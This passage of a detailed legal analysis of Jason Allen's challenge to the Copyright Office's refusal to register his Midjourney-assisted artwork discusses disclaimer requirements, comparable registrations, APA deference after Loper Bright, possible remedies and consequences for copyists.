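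The Office applies this rule to AI-generated material. According to *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025), the Office accepts in its Copyrightability Report that people can earn copyright when they select, arrange, coordinate or modify AI outputs with enough originality. Kashtanova's narrower registration for *Zarya of the Dawn* is an example.

The Register's 1965 list of the traditional elements of authorship included selection, so Allen might reasonably ask why choosing 50 images counts and choosing one does not. The difference is that assembling several things creates something that was not in any of them, such as the order of the panels in a comic book, while picking one finished image leaves it unchanged.

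The same rule can apply inside a single picture. In January 2025 the Office registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese", which Kent Keirsey made by repeatedly choosing regions of an AI-generated image and filling them with new AI-generated material. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of that material. Allen chose among whole images, at least until he began editing in Photoshop. Sarony worked more like Keirsey when he selected Oscar Wilde's costume and draperies, because he was choosing what would go into the picture.

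Even if a court treated Allen's choice as a kind of compilation, he would not get the protection he wants, because a compilation copyright covers the selection and arrangement but not the things selected. Allen might have a claim to the way he grouped his three State Fair entries, but it would not stop anyone from copying the Midjourney Output in "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" on its own.

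## The demand that Allen disclaim the AI-generated material

The Copyright Office refused Allen's application because he claimed the whole Work and would not exclude the Midjourney Output. He probably would have received a registration certificate if he had added a one-line disclaimer of that output to the form.

The Office was wrong to refuse the application if Allen authored the Midjourney Output, because he then had nothing to disclaim. Otherwise, he claimed material he didn't author, and the judge has to decide whether the Office could refuse the entire application for that reason.

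### Sections 409 and 410 of the Copyright Act

Section 409 of the Copyright Act lists what an application must contain, including the names of the author and the claimant, who owns the copyright. Under section 409(9), anyone registering a compilation or a derivative work must identify the preexisting works it uses and briefly describe the new material. Section 409(10) also requires "any other information" that the Register considers relevant to how the work came about or to the existence, ownership or duration of the copyright. A 1976 House report called this a catch-all clause that would let the Register obtain more specialized information.

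Section 409(9) fits the Midjourney Output awkwardly because it concerns preexisting works. The Office says that nobody authored the Output, and an image without an author may not be a "work" under a statute that protects "works of authorship". Section 409(10) avoids this problem because it is broad enough to cover a question about AI whether or not the Output is a "work".

Both provisions are about information, however, and the Office knew that the Work contained AI-generated material. It refused registration because Allen would not narrow his claim, so it must also rely on section 410, which governs when the Register registers or refuses a claim.

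Section 410(b) requires the Register to refuse registration if the deposited material is not copyrightable or if the claim "is invalid for any other reason". Allen could argue that the first ground doesn't apply, because the picture he deposited included his own Photoshop work, which the Office had found copyrightable in June 2023. The Office has a stronger argument on the second ground. A claim to a whole picture is at least partly invalid if the claimant authored only part of it, and nothing in section 410 suggests that the Register must register a claim she believes to be partly false.

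The U.S. Copyright Office also points out in its brief that the practice is much older than AI. A book application form in use as early as 1909 had a space for the "New Matter in This Version". If a publisher had already issued a substantial part of the book, the form asked for a brief statement of what was new. The Office says Congress wrote this practice into section 409 in 1976.

### The de minimis threshold and the 2023 guidance

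The Compendium requires applicants to disclaim material they can't claim if the work contains an "appreciable" amount of it, which the Office treats as more than a de minimis amount. Such material includes anything in the public domain, anything previously published or registered, and anything that belongs to someone else. A publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to a public domain novel, for example, must disclaim the novel. Applicants don't have to disclaim facts, ideas or direct quotations, such as a sentence that a historian quotes from a letter.

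The AI Registration Guidance of March 2023 applied this rule to AI. It tells applicants to disclose AI-generated content, briefly describe what the human author contributed, and exclude any AI-generated material that is more than de minimis. They may not name the AI program as an author. An applicant who is unsure how to fill in the form can state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the Office to follow up.

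The examiner who asked Allen to limit his claim in 2022 relied on the general rule, because this guidance did not exist yet. Allen could fairly complain that the form didn't tell him to mention AI, but this doesn't help him much, because the Office told him what it wanted before it refused him, and the guidance was in force by the time he lost his two requests for reconsideration.

The Office does not give a numerical threshold for "de minimis" in its brief. One workable test would be whether the AI-generated part would be creative enough for copyright if a person had made it. Under that test, even a small generated figure in the background might need a disclaimer, because *Feist* set a low bar for creativity. Allen's case doesn't depend on the exact threshold, since the Midjourney Output makes up most of the finished picture.

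### What the form and the certificate would have said

The Office's online application has a page called "Limitation of Claim", with one space for material that the applicant excludes and another for the new material that the claim covers. Allen could have completed it along these lines:

| Part of the application | As Allen filed it | With a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Jason Allen | Jason Allen |
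| Material excluded | None | Artwork generated by artificial intelligence |
| New material included | No limitation | Additions and edits to the artwork |

The Office would have needed little more than this. The Review Board told Allen that the requirement "does not call for a detailed list of the tools used" or for exact proportions. For ordinary derivative works, the Compendium accepts descriptions as short as "new artwork" and "some preexisting material".

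The resulting certificate would have named Allen as the author and covered what he added or changed in Photoshop, if the Office found those changes creative enough. It would not have covered the singers, the window or the light as Midjourney had generated them. It also would not have listed which details were his, so a reader would have had to compare the Work with the Midjourney Output to identify them.

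It is less clear what Allen should have written about the Gigapixel enlargement, whose status the Review Board left undecided. "Artwork generated by artificial intelligence" could cover only the Midjourney Output, or also the fine detail that Gigapixel added.

### Three registrations with similar limits

Kashtanova applied to register *Zarya of the Dawn* on September 15, 2022, six days before Allen's application, and, like Allen, did not mention AI. In February 2023, the Office issued a narrower registration that covers the text and the arrangement but excludes "artwork generated by artificial intelligence".

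This is essentially what the Office offered Allen, but it was worth much more to Kashtanova. Removing the Midjourney material leaves the comic with a written story and a plan for every page, but leaves "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with only Allen's retouching.

The *Zarya* decision also suggests how the Office might have treated Allen's retouching. The Office said that Kashtanova's edits to individual images "could provide human authorship" and that the new certificate would not exclude them. But it found the changes to one character's mouth too minor to count as authorship, and it could not tell what she had contributed to another image. If Allen only retouched flaws, as he told the examiner, a certificate with a disclaimer might have protected very little.

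Kashtanova later registered "Rose Enigma", a picture that an AI program produced from Kashtanova's own drawing and a prompt. The Office limited that registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible" in the picture and separable from the AI-generated expression. Kashtanova could meet this condition because the outlines of the drawing are still visible in the result. Allen might find it harder, because he retouched an image that Midjourney had already made, and the Office said in its first refusal that his contributions and Midjourney's were inextricably merged. The Office did not apply the "Rose Enigma" wording to him and seems to have been willing to accept a simpler limitation.

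Keirsey's registration of "A Single Piece of American Cheese" went further, because every visible part of that picture came from an AI program. The Office first refused to register it. Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, asked the Office to reconsider and supplied a time-lapse video showing him making about 35 edits. The Office then registered the picture.

The certificate covers only the arrangement, so someone could copy one of the generated pieces but probably not the whole composition. The video probably made a large difference. Allen gave the Office one intermediate image and no prompts, which made it much harder for him to show comparable choices.

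### The purposes the Office claims

The U.S. Copyright Office says in its brief that the disclaimer rule shows the examiner which parts of a work are not the applicant's, which helps the examiner judge whether the rest is enough to register. The Office adds that a limited claim gives the public a more accurate record and leaves the parties less to dispute if the owner later sues.

The strongest reason for the demand is that, under section 410(c), courts presume a copyright is valid if the owner registers the work before publication or within five years after it. Suppose Allen had a certificate for the whole Work and sued someone who had copied his singers. The defendant would first have to show that Midjourney had produced the singers without enough direction from Allen, but only Allen would have the prompts and the earlier images. The defendant could demand the prompts in the lawsuit, but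 many people who receive a threatening letter can't afford to litigate that far.

A short disclaimer would fix only part of this problem. A defendant would learn from it that Allen did not claim everything, but not whether he had painted a particular helmet. Still, it would remove the presumption for the AI-generated material, and a potential buyer or copyist would know to ask for the original image.

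The Office cites *Proulx v. Hennepin Technical Centers* (1981), in which a Minnesota federal court said that the Register may insist that applications clearly show the facts on which a copyright's scope, validity and ownership depend. The court wanted to prevent the public from being deceived or confused. That reasoning supports a demand for information about AI, though the decision predates disputes like Allen's.

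*Ashton v. United States Copyright Office* (2018) is procedurally closer to Allen's case. A federal court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal to register a work whose claimant would not remove a claim to unprotectable text. The Office cites the decision to show that it can refuse an application when the applicant insists on claiming too much. But whether Allen claimed too much depends on who authored the Midjourney Output, which *Ashton* doesn't resolve.

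The Office cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023) only by analogy. In that dispute between an artist and an arts company, a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. Allen's situation differs in two ways. He never got a registration, and the excluded material would have come from a program, which has no copyright or authorship credit to protect. But *Oliver* shows why an applicant might accept a narrower registration to reduce the risk that a court will invalidate it.

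The rule behind cases like *Oliver* is section 411(b) of the Act, which lets a court disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly included inaccurate information and the Register would have refused the application had she known it was inaccurate. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake of law does not count as knowing. An artist who sincerely believed that prompting made him the author of an image might therefore keep his registration. That defense would be harder for an artist whom the Office had already told three times that he was not the author.

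### Objections to the disclaimer

The line between using a tool and adding AI-generated material is often hard to draw. The Office wrote in its Copyrightability Report that using AI "to assist rather than stand in for human creativity" does not affect copyright. The principle is sensible, but many artists will not know how to apply it. If a photographer uses an AI feature to remove a tourist from a beach photo and the program fills the gap with sand, few people would expect a disclaimer. If the tourist was standing in front of a hotel and the program generates the missing part of the building, the need for a disclaimer is less clear, even though the photographer used the feature in the same way.

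The Office's changing treatment of Gigapixel shows that it has had trouble drawing this line too. If its officials could not settle on an answer after months of correspondence, it is unreasonable to expect a painter filling in the form at home to do better.

The rule also depends on applicants' honesty, because the Office relies mostly on what they tell it. An applicant less famous than Allen who didn't mention Midjourney might well have received a full certificate, as Kashtanova did at first. Section 411(b) discourages lying, but it takes effect only if someone later challenges the registration and proves what the applicant knew. Until then, applicants who disclose their use of AI can end up with narrower registrations than those who hide it.

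This is a serious weakness in the rule, but not much of a reason to abolish it. The Office also relies on applicants to say truthfully who wrote a book and whether it includes preexisting material. If the Office stopped asking about AI, the record would be less accurate, and dishonest applicants would be no worse off.

Allen's most important objection is that disclaiming the Midjourney Output would have made him concede the point in dispute. According to Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection*, he argued that his control over the process entitled the entire Work to protection without a disclaimer.

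One of the cases the Office cites makes his worry look reasonable. In *Express v. Fetish Group* (2006), a California federal court said that the application determines the scope of the registered copyright. If Allen had accepted a limited certificate and then sued someone for copying the singers, the defendant would have pointed to the disclaimer. He would also have found it harder to bring a case like this one, because the Office would have granted the application he filed instead of refusing it.

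The Office can answer that a disclaimer limits the registration and does not transfer or destroy any copyright. If Allen authored the Midjourney Output, he would still have owned the copyright in it after disclaiming it. That is true, but it would have been little help if he wanted to enforce the copyright, since he would generally need a registration to sue and the form would be evidence against him.

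One arguably fair compromise would be a certificate that recorded Allen's use of Midjourney but left his claim intact. The public would know about the AI, and a court could decide later who had authored what. The Office would probably reply that section 410(b) bars it from registering a claim it has found invalid, and that the certificate would still give Allen the presumption of validity for material he hadn't authored. That reply seems right to the extent that the Office was right about authorship, so the case for the compromise depends on the main dispute. Allen was entitled to refuse the disclaimer and seek a ruling, but his refusal doesn't show that the requirement is unfair.

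### Whether Allen has contested this ground

The U.S. Copyright Office complains in its brief that Allen's motion mentions the disclaimer requirement only once, and asks the judge to treat this as a concession. Munck Wilson's summary of the motion supports this description, since none of the five main arguments it lists is about the disclaimer. But Allen filed another brief in February 2026, after reading the Office's complaint, and could have answered it there, so the motion alone doesn't show that he has abandoned the point.

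Even the concession the Office wants would be limited. The Office asks the judge to treat Allen as accepting that it could require a disclaimer *if* the Work contains more than a de minimis amount of expression he did not author. Allen could accept this and still argue that he authored the Midjourney Output.

The condition could still hurt Allen, though, even if he wins in part. Suppose the judge finds that Allen's prompts determined the space helmets and the position of the window, while Midjourney determined the faces, the dresses and most of the light. Allen would then have authored part of the Midjourney Output, but the rest would be far more than de minimis, so he would still need a disclaimer, although a narrower one than the Office demanded.

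Allen therefore needs to show much more than a creative contribution to register the Work without a disclaimer. He has to show either that he authored nearly all of the Midjourney Output or that the Office had no power to make him exclude the rest. The first is difficult to show because he has not disclosed his prompts. Accepting the second argument would affect registrations that have nothing to do with AI, such as those for new editions of old novels.

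A finding that Allen authored some of the expression in the Midjourney Output would also mean that the Office asked him to disclaim too much. It asked him to limit his claim to his "direct creative authorship in the image" and treated everything in the Output as outside that authorship. It never considered a disclaimer that would have let him keep his claim to the parts he could trace to his prompts, perhaps because he gave it no way to identify them.

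### Registrations and guidance since 2025

Many applicants have accepted limits of this kind, according to the Office's figures. The count of "hundreds" comes from the Office's January 2025 Copyrightability Report, Part 2 of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its January 2026 brief, the Office said it had granted "thousands" of registrations for works created using AI. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reported that Perlmutter put the number at more than 6,000 on April 21, 2026.

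These figures are compatible if they are running totals, but the brief presents them confusingly. It cites the report for "thousands", although the report gives "hundreds", and later quotes the older figure without updating it. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) repeated "hundreds" in its account of the brief. Perlmutter's later figure makes "thousands" believable for January 2026.

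The total must have grown by more than 5,000 in less than 15 months, or more than 300 registrations a month. The increase is large but still only around 1 percent of the applications the Office receives. That share seems low given how many people now use AI to write, draw and make music. Some applicants probably used AI only for ideas or small corrections, which would not require a disclaimer. Others may have failed to disclose their use of AI. The totals can't show how many applicants were in each group.

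The registration totals also show little about how much protection those applicants got. A novel with one AI-generated illustration counts as one registration, and so does an AI-generated picture in which only a few edits are protected. The totals are good evidence that the Office doesn't reject works merely because they contain AI-generated material, as Allen sometimes implies it does, but not that it would have given him the copyright he wanted.

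The U.S. Copyright Office does not appear to have changed its registration rules in 2026. As of July, the newest registration guidance listed on its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* web page was the 2023 policy and a June 2023 webinar about it. The Office would probably still ask someone who submitted Allen's picture today to exclude the Midjourney Output.

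## What the judge may review and order

Under the APA, a district judge works much like an appeals judge. Judge Martínez is reviewing the Review Board's September 2023 decision and can set it aside if it was unlawful, but he does not examine Allen's application from scratch.

### The APA standard

A court sets aside an agency's decision if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The last phrase covers legal mistakes, and the rest covers bad reasoning. The U.S. Copyright Office's brief cites a 2022 Tenth Circuit case, under which a decision is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, did not consider the relevant factors, or made a clear error of judgment. The Tenth Circuit calls this standard "very deferential" and presumes that an agency acted validly until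 the challenger proves otherwise.

An agency's findings of fact stand if substantial evidence supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. If the record fairly supports two views, the judge must accept the agency's choice even if he would have made the other one.

Allen argues in his motion, as quoted by Munck Wilson, that the Office relied on "factors it never identified as being deciding". That would be a serious fault, since agencies have to explain their decisions, but the Board did explain that it had compared the two images and read Midjourney's documentation. Allen also complains that the Office registered works by Colleen Hoffenbacker, who generated images with AI and then painted them by hand. An agency acts arbitrarily if it treats similar cases differently for no reason, but Hoffenbacker's painting gives the Office an obvious reason.

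Allen also complains that the State Fair publicity prejudiced the first examiner. Even if it did, the judge is reviewing the Board's final decision, so Allen would have to show that the prejudice affected that decision.

### Why both sides want a decision without a trial

Agency review normally involves no witnesses or new evidence, so the jury Allen demanded would have nothing to do. Cross-motions for summary judgment suit such a case because both sides are arguing about the same closed file. The parties in *Thaler* also filed cross-motions, according to the opinion in CALI's casebook.

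In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge considers cross-motions for summary judgment separately and draws reasonable inferences against the party making each one. Judge Kaplan described this practice in *Mannion*, the photography case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Subject Matter of Copyright*. The practice fits agency review badly, because the judge isn't deciding whether a jury could find for one side. In *Olenhouse v. Commodity Credit Corp.* (1994), the Tenth Circuit told district courts to handle these cases as appeals and said motions for summary judgment don't belong in them. The Office cites *Olenhouse* in its brief, but for a different point.

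Judge Martínez will probably treat the motions as appeal briefs. This is slightly worse for Allen than ordinary summary judgment, because he can't ask the judge to resolve gaps in the evidence in his favor.

Neither side has conceded much by asking for a quick decision. The Office accepted some of Allen's facts for this motion only, so it could dispute them later. The judge can also deny both motions. According to Munck Wilson, Allen asked for judgment "as to the legal issue alone", so he could win on that issue and still not have a registration.

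### *Loper Bright* and deference to the Register

For 40 years, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, about ten months after the Board refused Allen and three months before he sued. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Chauvet and Mello (2024), in *What Chevron's Reversal May Mean for AI & Copyright*, wrote that the decision created uncertainty for the Copyright Office, which was about to offer guidance on new legal questions about AI.

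Allen relies on *Loper Bright* to ask for "a fresh set of eyes" on both the law and the facts, though he accepts that the Office's decision deserves some weight. He is right about the law but probably wrong about the facts, because *Loper Bright* left the deferential review of factual findings in place. He also cites trial court decisions that differ on how much deference the Register should get, including *Bonazoli v. R.S.V.P. International* (2005), where the court called the matter "unclear". But in an infringement suit like *Bonazoli*, the court isn't reviewing the Office's decision under the APA, so these cases help him less than they seem to.

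The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that the judge must interpret the Copyright Act independently. But it argues that the Board only applied a settled legal standard to the facts in the record, and that *Loper Bright* doesn't cover such decisions. It adds that courts have long deferred to the Register's expertise. In *Norris Industries v. International Telephone & Telegraph* (1983), the Eleventh Circuit deferred to the Register on both what the law means and how it applies to the facts.

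These older cases are weaker than they look. The part of *Norris* about interpreting the law is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*. The Office also cites *Varsity Brands v. Star Athletica*, a 2015 decision about cheerleading uniforms in which the Sixth Circuit faulted a trial judge for giving the Office too little deference. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2017, but it interpreted the statute for itself. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Court described the Compendium as a nonbinding manual that judges should follow only as far as it persuades them.

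The Office can still try to persuade the judge. *Loper Bright* allows courts to respect an agency's interpretation, especially one the agency has held consistently for a long time. The human authorship requirement easily qualifies, since the Office has applied it for decades. The comparison between prompts and instructions to a commissioned artist is much newer. The Office first published it as guidance in March 2023, while Allen's application was pending.

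Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also give an agency discretion, and the judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. Section 409(10) of the Copyright Act gives the Register discretion to ask for any information "regarded by the Register" as bearing on the copyright. This wording helps the Office defend its demand for information about AI. The Act has no similar wording that lets the Register decide what "author" means.

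### Law, fact and the questions in between

The amount of deference therefore depends on what kind of question the judge is answering. The main issues sort roughly as follows:

| Issue | Kind of question | When the judge can overrule the Office |
|---|---|---|
| What "author" means | Law | Whenever he reads the Act differently |
| Whether the Register may refuse a claim because it is too broad | Law | Whenever he reads the Act differently |
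| What an applicant must disclose about AI | Discretion given by Congress | If the demand was unreasonable or outside the Act |
| How Midjourney turned prompts into pictures | Fact | If substantial evidence is lacking |
| Whether Allen's part made him the author of the Midjourney Output | Mixed law and fact | Disputed |

The last question matters most. The Office's argument for deference on it is incomplete because it depends on a settled standard, and when the Board ruled, no court had decided how much control a prompt writer needs. Before applying the standard to Allen's prompts, a judge must decide what it requires of prompts, which is a question of law.

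The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankruptcy case, where it said that review of a mixed question depends on whether answering it mainly involves developing the law or weighing particular facts. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), it also held that judges decide for themselves whether copying was fair use, while accepting a jury's findings about the underlying facts. Neither case involved an agency, so neither settles the matter, but they suggest that the first case about prompting is more of a legal question than later ones would be.

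If Judge Martínez thinks authorship is a close call, the case could turn on whether he treats it as a question of law or of fact. Under deferential review, the Office wins close calls because its answer only has to be reasonable, whereas a judge using his own judgment could go either way. That would explain why Allen presents the dispute as one about the legal test. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) sums up his motion as an argument that the Office "applied the wrong legal standard". The Office instead describes the Board's conclusion as a finding that Allen did not control the details of the image.

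Allen would have much more trouble challenging the Office's factual account of how Midjourney works. The Office cites a Tenth Circuit rule that deference is greatest on technical matters within an agency's expertise. Allen could answer that the Office is expert in copyright, not diffusion models, and that the Board described its account of the program as "the Office's understanding". These are fair criticisms, but the Office had the company's description of the program, several prompts with their results, and Allen's account of his repeated attempts. That is probably substantial evidence, especially as Allen supplied little to contradict it.

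### The record and the missing prompts

The administrative record is at least 550 pages long. It includes Allen's correspondence with the examiner, the refusals, parts of the Compendium, Midjourney's documentation and the *Zarya of the Dawn* decision. According to a D.C. Circuit decision that the Office quotes, the judge should have "neither more nor less information" than the agency had.

Allen cites in his complaint exceptions that let courts in the Tenth Circuit look outside the agency's record in "extremely limited" circumstances. A court may do so if the agency ignored relevant factors and so left the record deficient, if it considered factors that it left out of the record, or if later evidence shows whether its decision was right.

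None of these exceptions seems likely to get the prompts into the record. The prompts are missing because Allen withheld them, not because the Office ignored them. They also aren't later evidence, since he wrote them before he applied. The exception for factors left out of the record fits his suspicions about the publicity better than it fits the prompts, but the record already shows that news coverage led the examiner to ask about Midjourney.

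The exception for later evidence might cover Keirsey's picture "A Single Piece of American Cheese", which the Office registered in January 2025. Allen could use it to argue that the Office now accepts some ways of choosing AI-generated material. But the comparison would be awkward for him because Keirsey documented his edits.

The Office also goes outside the record. Its brief cites its Copyrightability Report, its registration figures and Mollick's article on newer image generators, all of which came after the final refusal. Most of this is background, and a judge can consider a published report as legal argument. But if the Office used the report as evidence of what Midjourney could do in 2022, Allen could fairly object.

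The missing prompts hurt Allen most if the judge treats control as a question of fact. The Board had only his general description of them. On that evidence, it could reasonably find that the prompts left the details to Midjourney, even if the actual prompts would have shown otherwise. The judge can't assume that they were detailed, and Allen could have supplied them with either of his two requests for reconsideration.

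They matter less if he wins on the law. If the judge rejects the Office's view that no prompt, however detailed, could have made Allen the author of the whole Midjourney Output, the case would probably go back to the Office, which could reopen the file and ask for the prompts again. Winning on the law may therefore be the only way for Allen to use the prompts in this case, although he could submit them with a new application.

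### What the judge could order

In his complaint, Allen asks the judge to order the U.S. Copyright Office to register the Work. The Office says the judge has no power to do so and can at most send the application back for another decision (a remand). It also notes that Allen's later motion doesn't appear to ask for the order.

Its main authority is *Atari Games v. Oman*, about the video game *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out rows of colored bricks with a paddle and ball. The Register had refused registration, finding the game's simple shapes too uncreative for copyright. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back because it could not follow the Register's reasoning, and the Register refused again. In 1992, in an opinion by then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the court found the second refusal unreasonable, but it returned the application for "renewed consideration" instead of ordering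 registration.

In *Nova Stylings v. Ladd* (1983), the Ninth Circuit held that a trial court could not compel registration through mandamus, a separate order directing an official to perform a duty, because review under the APA was an adequate remedy. The case is less directly relevant because it doesn't settle what a court can order under the APA. *Coach v. Peters* (2005) is closer. There, a federal court in New York said it knew of no authority for ordering registration in an APA case, but it was a trial court, and the plaintiffs had cited no such authority.

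The Office also supports its position by calling the refusal "a discretionary act". This is hard to reconcile with the start of the same brief, where the Office says the Act prohibits it from registering invalid claims. Under Section 410, the Register "shall" register a valid claim and "shall" refuse an invalid one, which leaves little room for discretion once someone has decided whether the claim is valid.

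Remand is still the usual remedy, and Allen should expect it unless the judge rules that he authored the whole Work and that his application had no other defect. In that case, the Office would have no lawful reason to refuse registration, so a remand would be close to a formality.

Allen also asks for attorney's fees. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, a person who defeats the government can often recover fees unless the government's position was "substantially justified". The Office could probably meet that test, since no court had ruled on the question.

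### The possible rulings

A ruling for the Office on authorship could be broad or narrow. The judge might hold that prompts convey only ideas, so nobody can author an image by prompting alone, or he might hold only that Allen did not show enough control on this record. The narrow ruling seems more likely because the missing prompts make it easy to write and it avoids a rule about software the judge hasn't seen. A narrow ruling would end Allen's challenge to this refusal but leave the question open for an artist who kept and disclosed every prompt.

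The judge could also rule for the Office on the disclaimer alone. He would reason that Allen can't have authored everything in the Midjourney Output, that the part he didn't author was more than de minimis, and that the Office could therefore refuse an application that claimed all of it. He would not have to decide how much of the image Allen did author, which would appeal to a cautious judge. Allen's statement that "at least some" of the Work reflects his decisions makes this ruling easier.

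But the Board reasoned differently, treating the whole Midjourney Output as lacking a human author. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court generally has to judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave, not by reasons its lawyers or the judge think of later. Allen could argue that if the Office asked him to give up too much, it should have to decide again. The Office could reply that the mistake was harmless, because he refused to disclaim anything.

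Allen's most realistic victory is a finding of legal error. The judge might hold, for example, that the Office was wrong to require an author to "execute" the work, or that it should have asked whether any visual details came from his prompts. That would change the law, and the Office would have to reconsider his application under the correct test. But it could then ask for the prompts, find that they determined very little of the image, and refuse registration again, as it did after Atari's first appeal.

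The judge could also split the ruling, accepting that the Office may demand a disclaimer but rejecting the scope of this one. Allen would keep a claim to whatever he could trace to his prompts, and he and the Office would have to identify it. This may be the fairest result in principle, but it would be hard to carry out without the prompts.

An outright ruling that Allen authored the entire picture is the least likely outcome. The judge would have to adopt a generous definition of authorship and also find that Allen met it on a record that omits his best evidence.

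### Appeal and precedent

The losing side can appeal to the Tenth Circuit within 60 days of a final judgment. If the judge remands, an immediate appeal is less certain, because courts often hold that a remand is not final. They are more willing to let the agency appeal immediately, since it might otherwise have to apply a rule it considers wrong, with no later chance to challenge it.

The Tenth Circuit would review the Board's decision without deferring to Judge Martínez. It would use the same record, which does not include the prompts, and would face the same dispute over how much deference the Office deserves. A win before Judge Martínez would therefore protect either side less on appeal than a win after a trial with witnesses.

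Judge Martínez's ruling would bind the parties but not other courts or other judges in Colorado. The Office would have to obey it in Allen's case but could keep applying its guidance to everyone else. Other judges would still read the ruling closely because it would be the first of its kind.

A Tenth Circuit decision would bind the federal courts in Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. Applicants refused by the Office can generally sue where they live or in Washington, D.C., where *Thaler* is binding. If the Tenth Circuit sided with Allen, an artist in Denver could have a better case than one in Chicago with an identical picture, at least until another appeals court or the Supreme Court addressed the question.

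The ruling could also affect any later infringement suit by Allen, in which the court would otherwise decide copyrightability for itself. If Judge Martínez holds, using his own judgment, that Allen did not author the Midjourney Output, the defendant would argue that Allen can't litigate the point again. If the judge holds only that the Office's view was reasonable, Allen could answer that no court has yet decided who the author was.

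## What a ruling would change for artists, copyists and businesses

Allen says in his complaint that copying has "crushed" his ability to make money from the picture since the Office's final refusal. He cites Adrian Elton, a man in Australia who put the entire picture into his own artwork and posted about it in a Facebook group for Midjourney users. Elton wrote that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred". Allen also cites an Etsy listing for a reproduction, which he captured in a screenshot the day before he sued.

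Two copies are weak evidence of a ruined market, especially for a picture that had been in the national news, and Allen gives no sales figures from before or after the refusal. But Elton's comment is still useful evidence, because he copied openly and gave the lack of copyright as his reason.

*AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes people who dislike AI art and tell its makers they will copy it because it has no copyright. Recent targets include a viral video by the artist Antrofrog and a song credited to GAi. Guadamuz suspects that some of these people are wrong about the law. Many artists design their characters by traditional methods and use AI only to animate them, so someone who takes a frame from such a video may be copying a person's drawing.

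### Suing without a certificate

Allen could have sued Elton or the Etsy seller without waiting for the judge in Colorado. Section 411(a) of the Copyright Act lets applicants who were refused registration sue for infringement if they send the Register notice of the suit and a copy of the complaint. The Register then has 60 days to join the case and argue whether the work qualifies for registration.

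An artist whose application is still pending cannot yet sue, so an artist who wants to sue quickly is better off with a refusal than with no answer. In January 2026 a federal court in California dismissed *Gholami v. OpenAI* because the Office had not yet issued a certificate, according to the law blog Internet Cases.

An infringement suit would also have let Allen use his prompts as evidence, which he probably can't do in Colorado. A defendant might object that section 411(a) requires an application "in proper form" and that the Office said in June 2023 that Allen's was not. Allen would answer that the form was correct if he authored everything he claimed, so the court would probably still have to decide authorship.

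The main obstacle is money. Section 412 rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees for infringement that began before registration, unless the owner registers within three months of first publishing the work. Statutory damages are sums a court can award without proof of loss, usually from $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. Without them, Allen could still seek an order to stop the copying and recover his own losses or the copyist's profits, but the profits on a few Etsy prints probably wouldn't cover a day of legal fees.

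A win in Colorado could change this retroactively. Under section 410(d), a registration takes effect on the day the Copyright Office received an acceptable application, even if a court finds it acceptable only later. Allen's date would be September 21, 2022, before either of the copies he complains about, so he could seek statutory damages from people who had thought the picture was free to use. Their mistake would not be a defense, but it could reduce the award to as little as $200, and someone who had relied on the Office's three refusals would have a good argument for that. If Allen instead had to file a new application after a remand, the date would be later and he would probably lose the ability to seek statutory damages for those copies.

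Waiting for the ruling is also risky, because a copyright owner has only three years to sue over an infringement. Allen knew about both copies by September 2024, so his time to sue over them runs out by September 2027. Elton lives in Australia, which would complicate even a timely suit against him.

Two cheaper options are of limited use. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office, does not hear claims over works that the Office has refused to register. Allen could send Etsy a takedown notice, which doesn't require registration, and Etsy would normally remove the listing. But if the seller objected, Etsy could put it back unless Allen went to court. He does not say in his complaint whether he sent one.

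### What a copyist may take

If Allen has copyright only in his edits, anyone may copy the unedited Midjourney Output. In its brief, the U.S. Copyright Office compares him to an engraver who makes a mezzotint of an old painting and gains no rights in the painting itself. The Output is easy to find because the Office printed it beside the finished Work near the start of that brief.

Elton and the Etsy seller, however, seem to have copied the finished Work, including Allen's Photoshop edits. If those edits are creative enough for copyright and appear in the copies, both could be infringers even under the Office's view of the law.

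Allen may therefore have lost a chance at statutory damages by refusing to disclaim the Midjourney Output, since accepting the limited certificate the Office offered might have given him a registration before either copy appeared. He would still have had to identify his edits and show that the copyist took more than a trivial amount of them, which would be hard if he only retouched flaws. The copyist could also have continued by switching to the unedited image.

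Most people who copy AI-assisted pictures can't easily tell which details a person added, because only the artist has the unedited file. Copying such a picture therefore carries some risk, even if most of it is free to copy. An artist who edits an image and never publishes the original may get more protection in practice than the law provides.

The ruling could also affect Elton's own picture. If Allen has copyright in the whole Work, Elton gets no protection for any part of his picture that uses the Work unlawfully. He might avoid this if his copying was fair use, which permits some unauthorized copying for purposes such as commentary.

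Artists who start from their own photographs have a different argument, which a second lawsuit will test. Ankit Sahni fed his photograph of a sunset over a building into an AI program and told it to imitate Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, "Suryast", and FKKS's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that Sahni sued in federal court in California on May 8, 2026. Unlike Allen, who has no such earlier work, Sahni will still have copyright in his photograph even if he loses, and someone who copied the AI version could also be copying the photograph's composition.

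### A commissioned picture under both outcomes

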